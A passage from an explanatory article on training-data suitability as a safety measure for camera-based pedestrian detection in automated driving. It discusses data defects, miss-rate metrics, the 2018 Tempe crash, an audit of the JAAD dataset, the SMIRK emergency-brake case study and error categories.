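# Suitable training data as a safety measure for perception in automated driving

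## What suitable training data means and how data defects cause perception failures

To control a vehicle's steering, acceleration and braking, an automated driving system needs current information about the road, which its perception component supplies. This component takes in signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and outputs a list of objects and their positions. For camera images, deep neural networks have largely replaced older hand-designed methods. A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by fitting them to examples, which are called training data. Gaps in this data, or patterns that hold in the images but not on the road, can cause the network to make errors, and some perception errors injure people.

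Data suitability means the absence of those two defects. Researchers at Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich applied the term to pedestrian detection in 2020. This task involves finding every person in an image and marking where they are, and a car in city traffic can hardly do without it.

### How a detector learns from labelled images

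Annotators draw a bounding box around each pedestrian in a set of street images, and these boxes, the ground truth, are what the network should reproduce. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training setup, built on the public dataset CityPersons. The main body of each network, the backbone, had already been trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection. The team added output layers that estimate where the centre of a pedestrian lies, how tall the person is, and a fine correction to the position. In each round, the training procedure takes a batch of eight images, compares the network's output with the ground truth, condenses the disagreement into one number (the loss) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The team ran up to 50,000 rounds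 and varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images during training.

From each training run, the researchers kept the version of the network with the lowest error on a separate set of validation images. This step is common and easy to overlook, but it means that the validation images, like the training images, affect the final network. If they include no wheelchair users, the choice of version doesn't take into account how well each one detects wheelchair users.

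In use, the network outputs many overlapping boxes, each with a confidence score. Other software then removes the duplicates and drops every box whose score is below a threshold.

Nobody writes the rule that a learned perception function uses to recognise a pedestrian. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Gauerhof's dissertation, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024), points out that a learned function lacks this link. The images and their bounding boxes take the place of the rule. As Gauerhof wrote in *Data suitability* (2021), a University of York blog post, "the training data encodes the desired functionality". This specification consists only of examples, and training reinforces any regularity that reproduces the labels, whether or not an engineer would accept it as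 a reason.

### The two conditions, and the labels

A 2020 workshop paper by Lydia Gauerhof, Yuki Hagiwara, Christoph Schorn and Mario Trapp defines training data as suitable when it does not under-sample relevant content and is free from unintended correlations. Such data reflects the intended function, meaning what the perception component should do within the vehicle under stated conditions. Gauerhof reprints the paper in the dissertation.

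Under-sampling means having too few examples of some relevant content for the network to learn it reliably. The University of York post gives the example of pedestrians wearing shorts. If a team records all its footage between November and March, few of the labelled pedestrians will have bare legs, and in July the network may miss people in shorts whom it would have detected in trousers. A much larger dataset can have the same gap if all its images are from winter.

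Nobody can tell whether training data is relevant from the images alone, because relevance depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the developer designs the system to operate, including roads, speeds, weather and time of day. When Uber tested automated cars in Tempe, Arizona, it kept them to mapped routes on urban and rural roads other than highways, to 45 mph at most, and out of heavy rain and snow. It set no restriction on lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board lists these limits in its accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). For that ODD, images of people in shorts and of people in dark coats at ten at night are relevant, but images of people wading through a snowdrift are not.

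An unintended correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the data but has no bearing on the task. The post's example is a network that identifies dustbins as pedestrians. Gauerhof does not explain how this happens, but one possible cause is a dataset in which nearly every upright object of a certain height on the pavement is a person. The network could then learn to label any such object as a pedestrian, which would work on the training images but fail when there are dustbins on the pavement.

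The two conditions overlap more than the definition suggests. Gauerhof also imagines a detector that mistakes trees for pedestrians, and her remedy is to add more varied trees so the network can learn that they are not people. This is the same remedy as for under-sampling, applied to the background instead of the pedestrians. The distinction is still useful because extra data does not always break a correlation. Ten thousand more images from the same streets would add examples of everything but could leave the correlation unchanged.

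After the wrong pattern involving trees, Gauerhof expects others to turn up, one after another. Data collection ends only when somebody decides which behaviour is acceptable, and that decision depends on the components that process the detector's output. A tracking component may check the detections for plausibility, and a fusion component may correct their positions by combining several sources. So the same images could be suitable training data for one vehicle but not for another.

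Wrong labels are a third way for data to cause failures, and the two-part definition does not mention them. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, training treats that person as background and pushes the network towards ignoring similar people. In a test set, the same oversight makes a correct detection look like a false alarm. Gauerhof and her co-authors found missing labels and badly placed boxes when they studied their own detector's errors, and they called for better labelling. A team that checked only the definition's two conditions would miss random labelling errors, which are neither gaps in content nor correlations. The definition could be stretched to cover wrong labels, since mislabelled data hardly reflects the intended function, and a consistent omission, such as annotators always skipping people behind glass, is itself a misleading pattern.

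### How an error becomes a hazard

A false negative is a real object that the detector misses. If that object is a pedestrian, the rest of the system gets no signal to brake. A false positive is a detection where there is no such object, and it can make a vehicle brake hard on an open road with traffic close behind. Connected Automated Driving's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European glossary, gives the example of an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. Among false positives, Feifel and colleagues consider a second box on the same pedestrian far less disruptive than what they call a ghost detection, a box unrelated to any person in the scene.

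The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), provides the usual vocabulary for the steps between either kind of error and an accident. An older series, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448 covers cases where nothing is broken but the vehicle behaves dangerously because the function as designed is not good enough. The chain starts with a weakness, which the standard calls a functional insufficiency, in the specification or in the performance of what the engineers built. A triggering condition, something specific in the driving scene, exposes the weakness and can lead to hazardous behaviour.

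Take the shorts again. The winter footage leaves the network weak on bare legs. The weakness does nothing until somebody in shorts steps into the road, which is the triggering condition. The detector misses the person and the car drives on, which is the hazardous behaviour, and whether anyone comes to harm depends on the distance, the speed and whatever else in the car might intervene. The defect in the data sits one step before the chain, as a cause of the weakness. (A later specification, ISO/PAS 8800, takes up dataset defects as a subject of safety analysis in their own right.)

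A weakness can therefore stay hidden until the condition that triggers it occurs, so faultless test driving in winter is no evidence that the system will work in July. Developers can also intervene at more than one point. Better data addresses the weakness, restricting the ODD excludes the triggering condition, and a change elsewhere in the system, such as a second sensor that can apply the brakes without the camera network, keeps a missed detection from causing a collision.

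### What an average miss rate conceals

To find out how often a detector misses people, one must first decide what counts as finding them. By convention a detection matches a labelled pedestrian if the overlap of the two boxes is more than half of the area that they cover together. For a confidence threshold $c$ and $N$ test images, with $TP$, $FN$ and $FP$ the numbers of pedestrians found, pedestrians missed and false positives, the miss rate and the false positives per image are

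$$MR(c)=\frac{FN(c)}{TP(c)+FN(c)}, \qquad FPPI(c)=\frac{FP(c)}{N}.$$

A lower threshold lets more boxes through, which usually means fewer misses and more false alarms. Researchers who want a single figure use the log-average miss rate (LAMR), following the protocol of Dollár and colleagues (2011), in *Pedestrian Detection*. In the form that Eurocity Persons, a pedestrian dataset with its own benchmark, gives for it,

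$$LAMR=\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f\in F}\ln MR(c_f)\right), \qquad F=\{10^{-2},\,10^{-1.75},\,\dots,\,10^{0}\}.$$

Here $c_f$ is the threshold at which the false positives per image come closest to $f$ without exceeding it. LAMR is thus the geometric mean of nine miss rates, taken at points that run in even logarithmic steps from one false positive per hundred images to one per image. Lower is better. (Feifel and colleagues print the second point as $10^{-1.78}$, evidently a slip, since nine evenly spaced exponents from −2 to 0 lie 0.25 apart.)

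LAMR is useful for ranking detectors but a poor guide to whether a detector is safe, because it averages the miss rate over nine thresholds and a car runs at only one at a time. At the middle threshold, which gives one false positive per ten images, a detector processing ten camera images a second would produce one false detection per second on average, before any later filtering.

The figure also depends on which pedestrians the test counts. The usual "reasonable" subset of CityPersons includes pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues show a scene in which this rule leaves out a person standing directly in front of the car. They propose a separate count for clearly visible pedestrians within braking distance, which they put at 22 metres for a car at 30 km/h. On Eurocity Persons' *Detection benchmark*, now closed and preserved as a snapshot, the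 top daytime entry has a LAMR of 4.2% on "reasonable" pedestrians but 21.6% on occluded ones, who are partly hidden from the camera.

Unlike occlusion, most groups of pedestrians do not have their own column, and an invented example shows how an overall miss rate can hide failures on a small group. A test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 use wheelchairs. At the chosen threshold the detector misses 500 people, or 5%. It misses 40 of the wheelchair users, or 40%, and 460 of the other 9,900, or about 4.65%. If the team improved the detector until it missed wheelchair users at the same rate as everyone else, the overall miss rate would fall by only 0.35 percentage points, from 5% to 4.65%. The team could get the same reduction by detecting 35 more of the other pedestrians and no more wheelchair users. A team that judges the detector only by its overall miss rate has no reason to prefer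 the first improvement, and would probably choose the second if it were cheaper.

Wheelchair users form what engineers call a slice, a subset of the data that shares a describable feature. Test sets, like training sets, can under-sample a slice, and looking at slices helps only if the test set has enough people in them. Missing 40 of 100 wheelchair users is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 30 to 50%. If the test set had included only ten wheelchair users and the detector had missed four, the range would have been about 12 to 74%, and the team could not have told a disastrous miss rate from a modest shortfall.

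This is a problem for anyone who has to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Gauerhof observes that the best method on a benchmark may still not be good enough, and that a function with a worse average may be safe if it meets its safety requirements. A claim that the training data is suitable seems to belong in a safety case, but it is difficult to support. Gauerhof and her co-authors regard the data as balanced once the network behaves reliably in all relevant circumstances within the ODD. On that reading, the data's suitability cannot be independent evidence that the network is reliable, because it is inferred from that reliability.

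### The Tempe crash and the limit of a data measure

Even a sound claim about the training data would cover only some of the possible failures. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the system's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar then classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, and alternated between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle, as unknown again and finally as a bicycle. The system never classified her as a pedestrian.

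Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects while she walked steadily towards the car's lane, and predicted that each would either stand still or travel along the next lane. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the system's braking limits, and for that case the design provided only a warning tone and a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

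| Fault | Where a remedy would lie | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The system never classified her as a pedestrian | Possibly in the data: more people pushing bicycles, at night, away from crosswalks | In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 classified her correctly at 88 metres |
| It discarded her positions at each change of class | Design of the tracking | Uber's software keeps them |
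| It did not treat crossing between crosswalks as a likely goal for a pedestrian | Specification | Uber added that goal |
| It paused before emergency braking, and did not brake fully just to soften an impact | Design of the braking | Uber removed both restrictions |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove | Design of the vehicle | Uber leaves it on |

Better training data might have prevented only the fault in the top row, and even that is an inference, because neither of the NTSB's explanations for the failed classification is a finding about training data. In one passage the NTSB cites a design that did not account for jaywalkers, and in another the general difficulty of identifying objects. The classes in the crash record came from radar and lidar, so the lesson applies to a camera network only by analogy.

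The fault in the bottom row may have mattered more than any dataset. Volvo simulated the crash with its standard braking system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

If better data had kept the classification at "pedestrian" from the start, that might have been enough, because the software could predict a crossing from the observed speed of someone it classified as a pedestrian throughout. If the software had instead kept her earlier positions, even with the same muddled classifications, it would have had a moving object of uncertain type on course for its lane, which is reason enough to slow down. Fixing the tracking would also help with the next object that the network cannot classify, whereas new training images help mainly with people who resemble the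 ones in them. Uber probably had enough chances to collect such images. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing where there was no crosswalk.

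## Data requirements written in advance: pedestrians at crossings and an emergency brake

For training data to count as evidence in its own right, someone must specify what the data has to contain before training begins, and derive those requirements from what the vehicle has to do. Anyone can then check the data against the requirements without running the network. Two research groups have published such requirements in full, one for a pedestrian detector at crossings and one for an emergency brake.

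### From a rule about stopping to fourteen data requirements

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) begins with a rule for the whole car: it shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The rule would also apply to a car without machine learning. The authors, from Bosch and the University of York, leave aside the rule that the car should not stop unnecessarily. Their ODD is British roads in daylight and in variable weather, including fog, and they assume that people cross only at the crossing. A Bosch stereo camera above the rear-view mirror supplies 30 images a second.

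The next step is to set requirements for the detector. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position (requirement 1, or RQ1). "Close" means within one metre, and the car treats everybody in that zone as about to cross, which is cautious and will cause some unnecessary stops. The detector may miss a person in no more than one frame in five (RQ1.1), because the component that receives its output ignores changes that last a single frame. It must place each person within 50 cm of their actual position (RQ1.2), a margin the authors judge sufficient. It must meet these requirements in every situation within the ODD (RQ2) and despite defined component failures (RQ3).

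The 50 metres need checking, because the data has to cover whatever distance the detector has to cover. The authors assume that comfortable braking on a damp road takes off 20 km/h every second, and conclude that a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate the car stops in three seconds. Its speed $v$ is 16.7 m/s and its deceleration $a$ is 5.56 m/s², so the braking distance is

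$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{16.7^2}{2\times 5.56}\approx 25\text{ m}.$$

The other 25 metres would give the car one and a half seconds at full speed to confirm the detection and apply the brakes. That is a sensible allowance, but the paper mentions no reaction time. Three seconds at a constant 60 km/h also come to exactly 50 metres, so the authors may have forgotten that the car slows down as it brakes. If so, the mistake errs on the side of safety, but the people collecting data would have to find and label many more small figures, since a pedestrian at 50 metres is half as tall in the image as one at 25.

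The data requirements are grouped under four properties that Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson proposed for training data in 2019, which are that it should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The relevance requirements come from the ODD and the car. The images must show British types of crossing and pedestrian, and the camera must resemble the car's own, because lenses differ in how they distort the image, darken its corners and blur its colours. The completeness requirements come mostly from RQ2, which requires the detector to work in every situation, so the data must contain the range of weather, light, people, distances and occlusion. RQ3 adds images that show the effects of failures, such as a scratched lens. Engineers should identify these failures through a failure analysis of the system.

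The derivation is tighter for the accuracy requirements. If an annotator's box cut off an outstretched arm, a detector could reproduce the box and seem to meet the 50 cm limit even though the arm lay outside the box, so RQ14 requires the box to enclose the whole person. Enormous boxes could satisfy RQ14 but would make the car treat free road as occupied, so RQ15 caps the excess at 10% in any dimension. RQ16, which requires correct labels on every pedestrian, derives from the limit on missed frames. One requirement, RQ17, covers balance.

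### The audit of JAAD

Gauerhof and colleagues then compared their list with JAAD, a public dataset made at York University in Canada to study how drivers and pedestrians respond to each other. *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) describes the dataset as 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, cut from about 240 hours of driving.

| | What the data must contain | Finding for JAAD |
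|---|---|---|
| RQ4–5 | Road images from a vehicle's viewpoint, with UK types of crossing | Not met: no UK locations, and no pelican crossings (signals that pedestrians operate by a button) |
| RQ6 | Pedestrians of types that use UK crossings | Not met: children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, gaps in skin colour and ethnicity, no umbrellas or waterproofs |
| RQ7 | The image format of the car's sensors | Met |
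| RQ8 | The camera position in the car | Met: below the mirror instead of above it |
| RQ9 | A sufficient range of environmental factors | Rain and snow, but no fog and no variation in the sun's position |
| RQ10 | A sufficient range of pedestrians | Various ages, heights and walking speeds, groups of up to 11, but nobody running |
| RQ11 | A sufficient range of distances | Not met: most pedestrians are very close to the car |
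| RQ12 | A sufficient range of occlusion | Some people behind gates or cars; no verdict |
| RQ13 | A sufficient range of failure effects | Not met: none |
| RQ14–16 | Boxes of the right size, and every pedestrian labelled | Unknown: no account of how anyone checked the labels |
| RQ17 | Comparable representation of each relevant class and feature | Unknown: the user of a public dataset has no control over the numbers |

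The dataset is also smaller than the audit makes it sound. According to the audit, about 82,000 images are available from each of 25 videos of crossings, but no clip is long enough for that. York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset*, the official page, gives 82,032 frames for the entire collection. At 30 frames a second, as *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* (2021) reports, that is about 46 minutes of footage. Frames from one clip show the same people in the same street, so the 346 clips are a better measure of variety than the 82,032 frames. The clips are not very varied either. The location table in the JAAD paper assigns 287 of them to Kremenchuk, a city in Ukraine. (The table adds up to 357 clips, not 346, but the share is about 80% either way.)

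Some of the audit's verdicts are debatable. Kotseruba and colleagues report a few clips filmed at night, sunset and sunrise, and mention people with umbrellas and hooded jackets, which the audit lists as missing. A few such clips would hardly be a sufficient range, so the overall result stands, but the discrepancy shows that the answer to even a yes-or-no question about content depends on who looked and how thoroughly. The audit also seems too lenient on RQ7, which was meant to catch differences between lenses. It passes RQ7 on image resolution alone, although the same paper later points out that JAAD was filmed with consumer cameras instead of the usual vehicle sensors.

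The labels were probably worse than "unknown". The JAAD paper states that the annotators drew boxes only around pedestrians who interacted with the driver or required the driver's attention. This rule alone would have made the dataset fail RQ16, because it left out everybody else on the pavement. York University's page now lists 2,786 pedestrians, of whom only 686 have behaviour annotations, which suggests that the team later added boxes for bystanders. Other datasets still have similar gaps. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, shows a scene from PIE, a similar collection from Toronto, in which two people who are plainly crossing have no annotation.

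Other researchers have since supplied counts for occlusion and balance that the audit lacked. *Is the Pedestrian going to Cross?* (2018) classes about 18% of JAAD's boxes as partly occluded and 11% as heavily occluded. RQ12 gives no means of deciding whether that range is sufficient. Of the 686 annotated pedestrians, 495 cross the street and 191 do not. This imbalance matters a good deal to software that predicts whether somebody will cross, but a detector only has to find the person. The detector could still suffer indirectly, because RQ1 includes people who stand waiting at the kerb, and samples of walking people outnumber samples of standing people by five to one in the data that *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* uses for training.

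Gauerhof and colleagues expected a public dataset to fail, and they suggest filming at British crossings, generating images in other weather, and masking parts of pedestrians to imitate occlusion. They also suggest comparing the detector's performance on groups and on individuals, and collecting more images of groups if it does worse on them. This last remedy already relies on the network's behaviour to decide what the data lacks.

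### What the miss rates could not settle

The detector the team trained on JAAD had a log-average miss rate (LAMR) of 29.03% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. The breakdown by height and occlusion is more informative.

| Height in pixels | No occlusion | 25–75% occluded | More than 75% occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
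| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

For unoccluded people, the LAMR is almost six times as high at 50–75 pixels as at 100–200. This seems predictable from RQ11, since the audit found that the dataset lacks distant pedestrians. The table cannot confirm that this gap caused the higher LAMR, because small figures also contain less detail and are harder for any detector. To separate the two causes, the team would have had to add distant pedestrians, retrain and measure again. The paper also describes no split between training and test images, so the results may overstate the detector's performance.

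RQ1 concerns people at 50 metres, and none of these rows can be matched to that distance without knowing the camera. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, the format of most JAAD clips, an adult of 1.75 metres standing 50 metres away is at least 50 pixels tall only if the camera's horizontal field of view is no wider than about 48 degrees. JAAD's makers describe their cameras as wide-angle, so most people at 50 metres were probably too small to appear in the table, and the LAMR at that distance could be worse than 46.78%.

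RQ1 also gives no tolerable miss rate against which to judge the 29.03%. RQ1.1 comes closest with its one frame in five, but the team had no software that could follow a person from frame to frame and count the misses. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, find the derivation compelling as an illustration but object that it offers no general approach for turning a rule about the car into a requirement on one component. Their own template starts from a tolerable probability of crashes due to misperception. For each dangerous scenario, engineers work out which sequences of errors would cause a crash, for example missing objects within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames, and then limit how often such sequences may occur. This would provide a reason for "one in five", or a better figure, but it gives little guidance on how many training images a team needs to reach that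 figure.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake with data made to order

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapts many of the crossing requirements and gives them numbers. SMIRK is an open-source emergency brake for pedestrians, built by the research institute RISE and several companies in Sweden. It runs only in a simulator, and its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

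When the radar detects an object ahead and a collision is less than four seconds away, the software passes the current camera image to YOLOv5s, a compact off-the-shelf object detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a run-time monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. This check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a person. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, with large errors if the image is unlike those it was trained on. If the error exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the object and the car does not brake for it. Otherwise, if the detection also passes a few plausibility rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

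The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, to build the safety case. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verifying the trained network, and deploying it in the larger system. Every stage ends with an argument, and the developers must produce 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence in total. In the data stage, they write and justify data requirements, then assemble three separate datasets, for development, internal testing and verification. The verification data must not influence training. For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network ran the verification.

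The twenty data requirements fall under the same four properties as before. The team deliberately removed the word "sufficient". The data must include the *complete* range of environmental factors in the ODD, *all* types of pedestrian, *all* viewing angles of an upright person, and *all* distances from 10 to 100 metres. Such absolute requirements are feasible only because the ODD is tiny: a country road between green fields in clear weather, with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. "All types of pedestrian" means the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue.

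Scripts then generated the data in a simulator. A figure crosses the road from the left or the right at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which makes 560 scenarios, and walks or runs along the road in another 56. Repeating these 616 scenarios with each of eight figures gives 4,928, and the team added 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Each person's position is already available from the simulator, so nobody had to label the 185 GB of data by hand. Automated checks on the finished dataset also compare colour distributions, which would reveal a batch of night-time images included by mistake.

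The team had to decide how to balance the dataset between children, men and women. According to Swedish statistics, people under 20 make up 23% of the population, 27% of the victims of collisions between vehicles and pedestrians, and 12% of those killed, and any of these shares could serve as a target. The team modelled the dataset on deaths, with some extra women to counter a possible gender bias, and arrived at 12.5% children, 50% men and 37.5% women.

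To keep the tests independent, the team divided the data by figure. They used two men and one woman for development, another man and woman for internal testing, and a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker for verification, so there were no children in the training data. This is a reasonable way to test whether a detector can recognise people it wasn't trained on. But the requirements on gender, age and types of pedestrian apply to "the data set" as a whole, so the requirement to include children can be met even when the network is trained on only three adults.

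### The road worker in the results

The independent verification concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The verification counts also show which pedestrians the system missed, both with the detector alone and after the monitor rejected some detections.

| Slice of the verification data | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
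| Nearer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Touching the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| "Male" | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| "Female" | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Children | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The system missed children more often than the other two simulated figures, but nearly all the misses were beyond 80 metres and so outside the ODD. Within 80 metres it detected more than 99% of the children. A network can evidently detect a kind of pedestrian that its training data omits, at least if a simulated boy on an empty road looks much like a simulated adult.

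The row labelled "male" is more troubling. The only man in the verification data is the road worker, so the row shows what happened to one person in clothes that the training data lacked, not how the system handles men in general. The detector found him almost every time, but the monitor then rejected some of those detections. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added, and every added miss was within 50 metres. All three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so each should make up about a third of the close-range images. That puts the road worker's miss rate there between 8% and 9%, above the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues report 3.2% for all pedestrians together, which is within the limit, and single out children as the most troublesome slice.

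The car braked in time in all four driving tests that involved the road worker, so the rejections don't affect every approach, but they still point to a flaw in the safety argument. SMIRK requires the component to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. A monitor built to do so will also reject real people who do not resemble that data, and its rejections are permanent. A run-time monitor does not necessarily protect against gaps in the training data. This one was trained on the same three adults as the detector, and it caused the system to miss pedestrians because of a gap that would otherwise have been harmless.

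The team could not just remove the monitor, because without it the detector produced false positives in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, more than double the permitted 0.1%. The monitor reduced the rate to 0.015%. In internal testing, most of the false positives had been cones and spheres. The development data includes non-pedestrian objects, as the specification requires, but they are all cylinders, so anything else that stands in the scene is a person. The team created this unintended correlation while following its own specification. It also recognises the wider problem that nothing appears in a simulator unless somebody scripts it, but leaves open how to specify negative examples for synthetic data.

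SMIRK's ODD contains no objects that could hide a pedestrian, so "occluded" means only that the pedestrian touches the edge of the image. Even this mild occlusion produced the highest miss rate in the table. The car also hit the pedestrian in two of its 25 main driving tests. It braked at the first opportunity both times, but the pedestrian had started no more than 20 metres away, so no training data could have prevented the collisions.

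SMIRK's version of the one-in-five rule allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences in the verification data had two or more misses, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

### How much is sufficient?

The crossing paper uses "sufficient range" in all five of its completeness requirements without defining how much is sufficient. "Comparable representation" in RQ17 is also vague, and it is hard to take literally because equal numbers for every relevant feature would mean as many wheelchair users as people on foot. Data that reflected actual traffic would then fail the requirement.

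Even exact numbers would apply only to features that somebody had thought of. Gauerhof and colleagues describe a range of pedestrians by age, size, number, gait and pose, but not clothing, although the audit does cover waterproofs. A dataset recorded in winter could satisfy every item on that list and still contain nobody in shorts. Exact numbers would also not rule out correlations between features, because a dataset can contain many examples of every feature while two of them always occur together. None of the fourteen requirements forbids this, though RQ17 may catch some cases.

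Defenders of the approach can reply that an incomplete list can still be useful. A data team can start work immediately on gaps such as "no fog" and "nobody running", and the crossing paper claims only that explicit requirements expose deficiencies and show what work remains. The SMIRK case also supports the defenders. An outsider can find the road worker, the cylinders and the two versions of the limit only because the team published its specification, its division of the data and its results by slice.

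Recent work tries to replace "sufficient" with a measurement. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral plan from the Technische Universität Ilmenau published in 2026, proposes to describe the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the possible movements of the vehicle, those of other road users, and an environment such as a highway with at least 500 lux of light. Logical constraints remove impossible combinations, and a mapping then assigns to every scenario $s$ the set $D(s)$ of data points that show it. Rabe wants to assess three properties, the first two of which one can write as

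$$|D(s)|\ge 1 \quad\text{(completeness)}, \qquad |D(s)|\ge n \quad\text{(sufficient support)}$$

for every scenario $s$, while the third asks whether the data is distributed over the scenarios without bias. Developers would collect data where support is too low and discard data that no scenario needs. Rabe plans to try this on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, three public driving datasets, and has no results yet.

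The number of scenarios is one obstacle, since ten features with five values each make almost ten million combinations. Testers often settle for covering every *pair* of values, and SMIRK's developers say that this reduced 2,430 combinations to 25 driving tests. But six pedestrian figures and five walking directions form 30 pairs, and each test can contain only one of them. The 25 tests therefore cannot cover all 30 pairs unless the team ruled some out, which the paper does not mention. Discarding data is also risky, because an image that looks redundant under the listed features may be the only one that shows a pedestrian with bare legs.

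The larger obstacle is setting $n$, the number of images required. A team can learn from an ODD that it needs images of cyclists in fog, but not whether it needs fifty or five thousand, because that depends on how hard those cyclists are for the network to detect. The obvious way to find out is to train the network, check which people it misses, and add data until it detects them.

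## Reading data defects from a pedestrian detector's errors

*Considering Reliability of Deep Learning Function to Boost Data Suitability* (Gauerhof, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way for engineers to work out which images are worth collecting from the errors a detector makes, such as the people it misses. The central idea of this workshop paper, which defined suitable data, is that a network's repeated errors indicate what its training data lacks.

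### Ten kinds of error

The detector combines SqueezeNet, a compact image network, with a second network that proposes regions where a pedestrian might be. The team trained it on JAAD. It is evidently the same detector as in the crossing paper, since the LAMR is 29.03% in both papers. For the error analysis, the team used eight JAAD test videos in different weather. Some show a plaza with a car park and a shopping mall, and the others show a street with shops, traffic and sculptures.

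Software can easily compare the detector's output with the labels, frame by frame. A frame counts as wrong if it contains at least one false negative or false positive, and as correct otherwise. Each video is then plotted over time as a bar, with correct frames in green and wrong ones in red. The team did the next step by hand, watching the red segments to find what the errors had in common, and arrived at ten categories.

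| | Error | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misses an occluded pedestrian | Collect more data of this kind |
| 2 | Misses a fully visible pedestrian | Collect more data of this kind |
| 3 | Misses a "camouflaged" pedestrian, who hardly stands out from the background | Collect more data of this kind |
| 4 | Places the box away from the labelled position | Improve the labels |
| 5 | Finds a pedestrian whom the annotators did not label | Improve the labels |
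| 6 | Takes a random object for a pedestrian | Collect more data of this kind |
| 7 | Takes a signpost, lamppost, traffic light or barrier pole for a pedestrian | Collect more data of this kind |
| 8 | Takes a tree or its branches for a pedestrian | Collect more data of this kind |
| 9 | Takes a statue for a pedestrian | Collect more data of this kind |
| 10 | Detects the same pedestrian twice | Collect more data; better labels should also help |

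The paper also proposes a remedy that applies across the table. Annotators would record how dangerous each situation is so that the team can over-sample rare, dangerous events.

Categories 4 and 5 alone justify the manual inspection. In most category 4 cases, the detector's box fits the person better than the annotator's. An automatic count would record these cases as detector errors, and a team that responded by filming more streets would pay for more images with the same labelling problem.

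The other categories vary in how useful they are to a data team. A team can go out and film "trees" and "statues". "Fully visible pedestrian" and "random object" look more like catch-alls for errors that the inspectors could not explain, and a request for more fully visible pedestrians would describe about 70% of the boxes already in JAAD. In one street video, the paper attributes many of these misses to people being far away. A request for more distant pedestrians would be much more useful, and it agrees with the audit's finding that JAAD has too few of them.

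Training a detector on many statues labelled as background, so that it stops mistaking them for pedestrians, might also make it reject real people. In a single image, a statue differs from a person standing still mainly in colour, material and perhaps a plinth, so the network might start to reject a man in a grey coat waiting at the kerb. The team did not test for this. It does remark that how serious the false detections are may depend on later components, such as software that predicts motion. Such software could detect that a statue never moves, which would make filming statues for the training data unnecessary.

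### Why runs of errors matter

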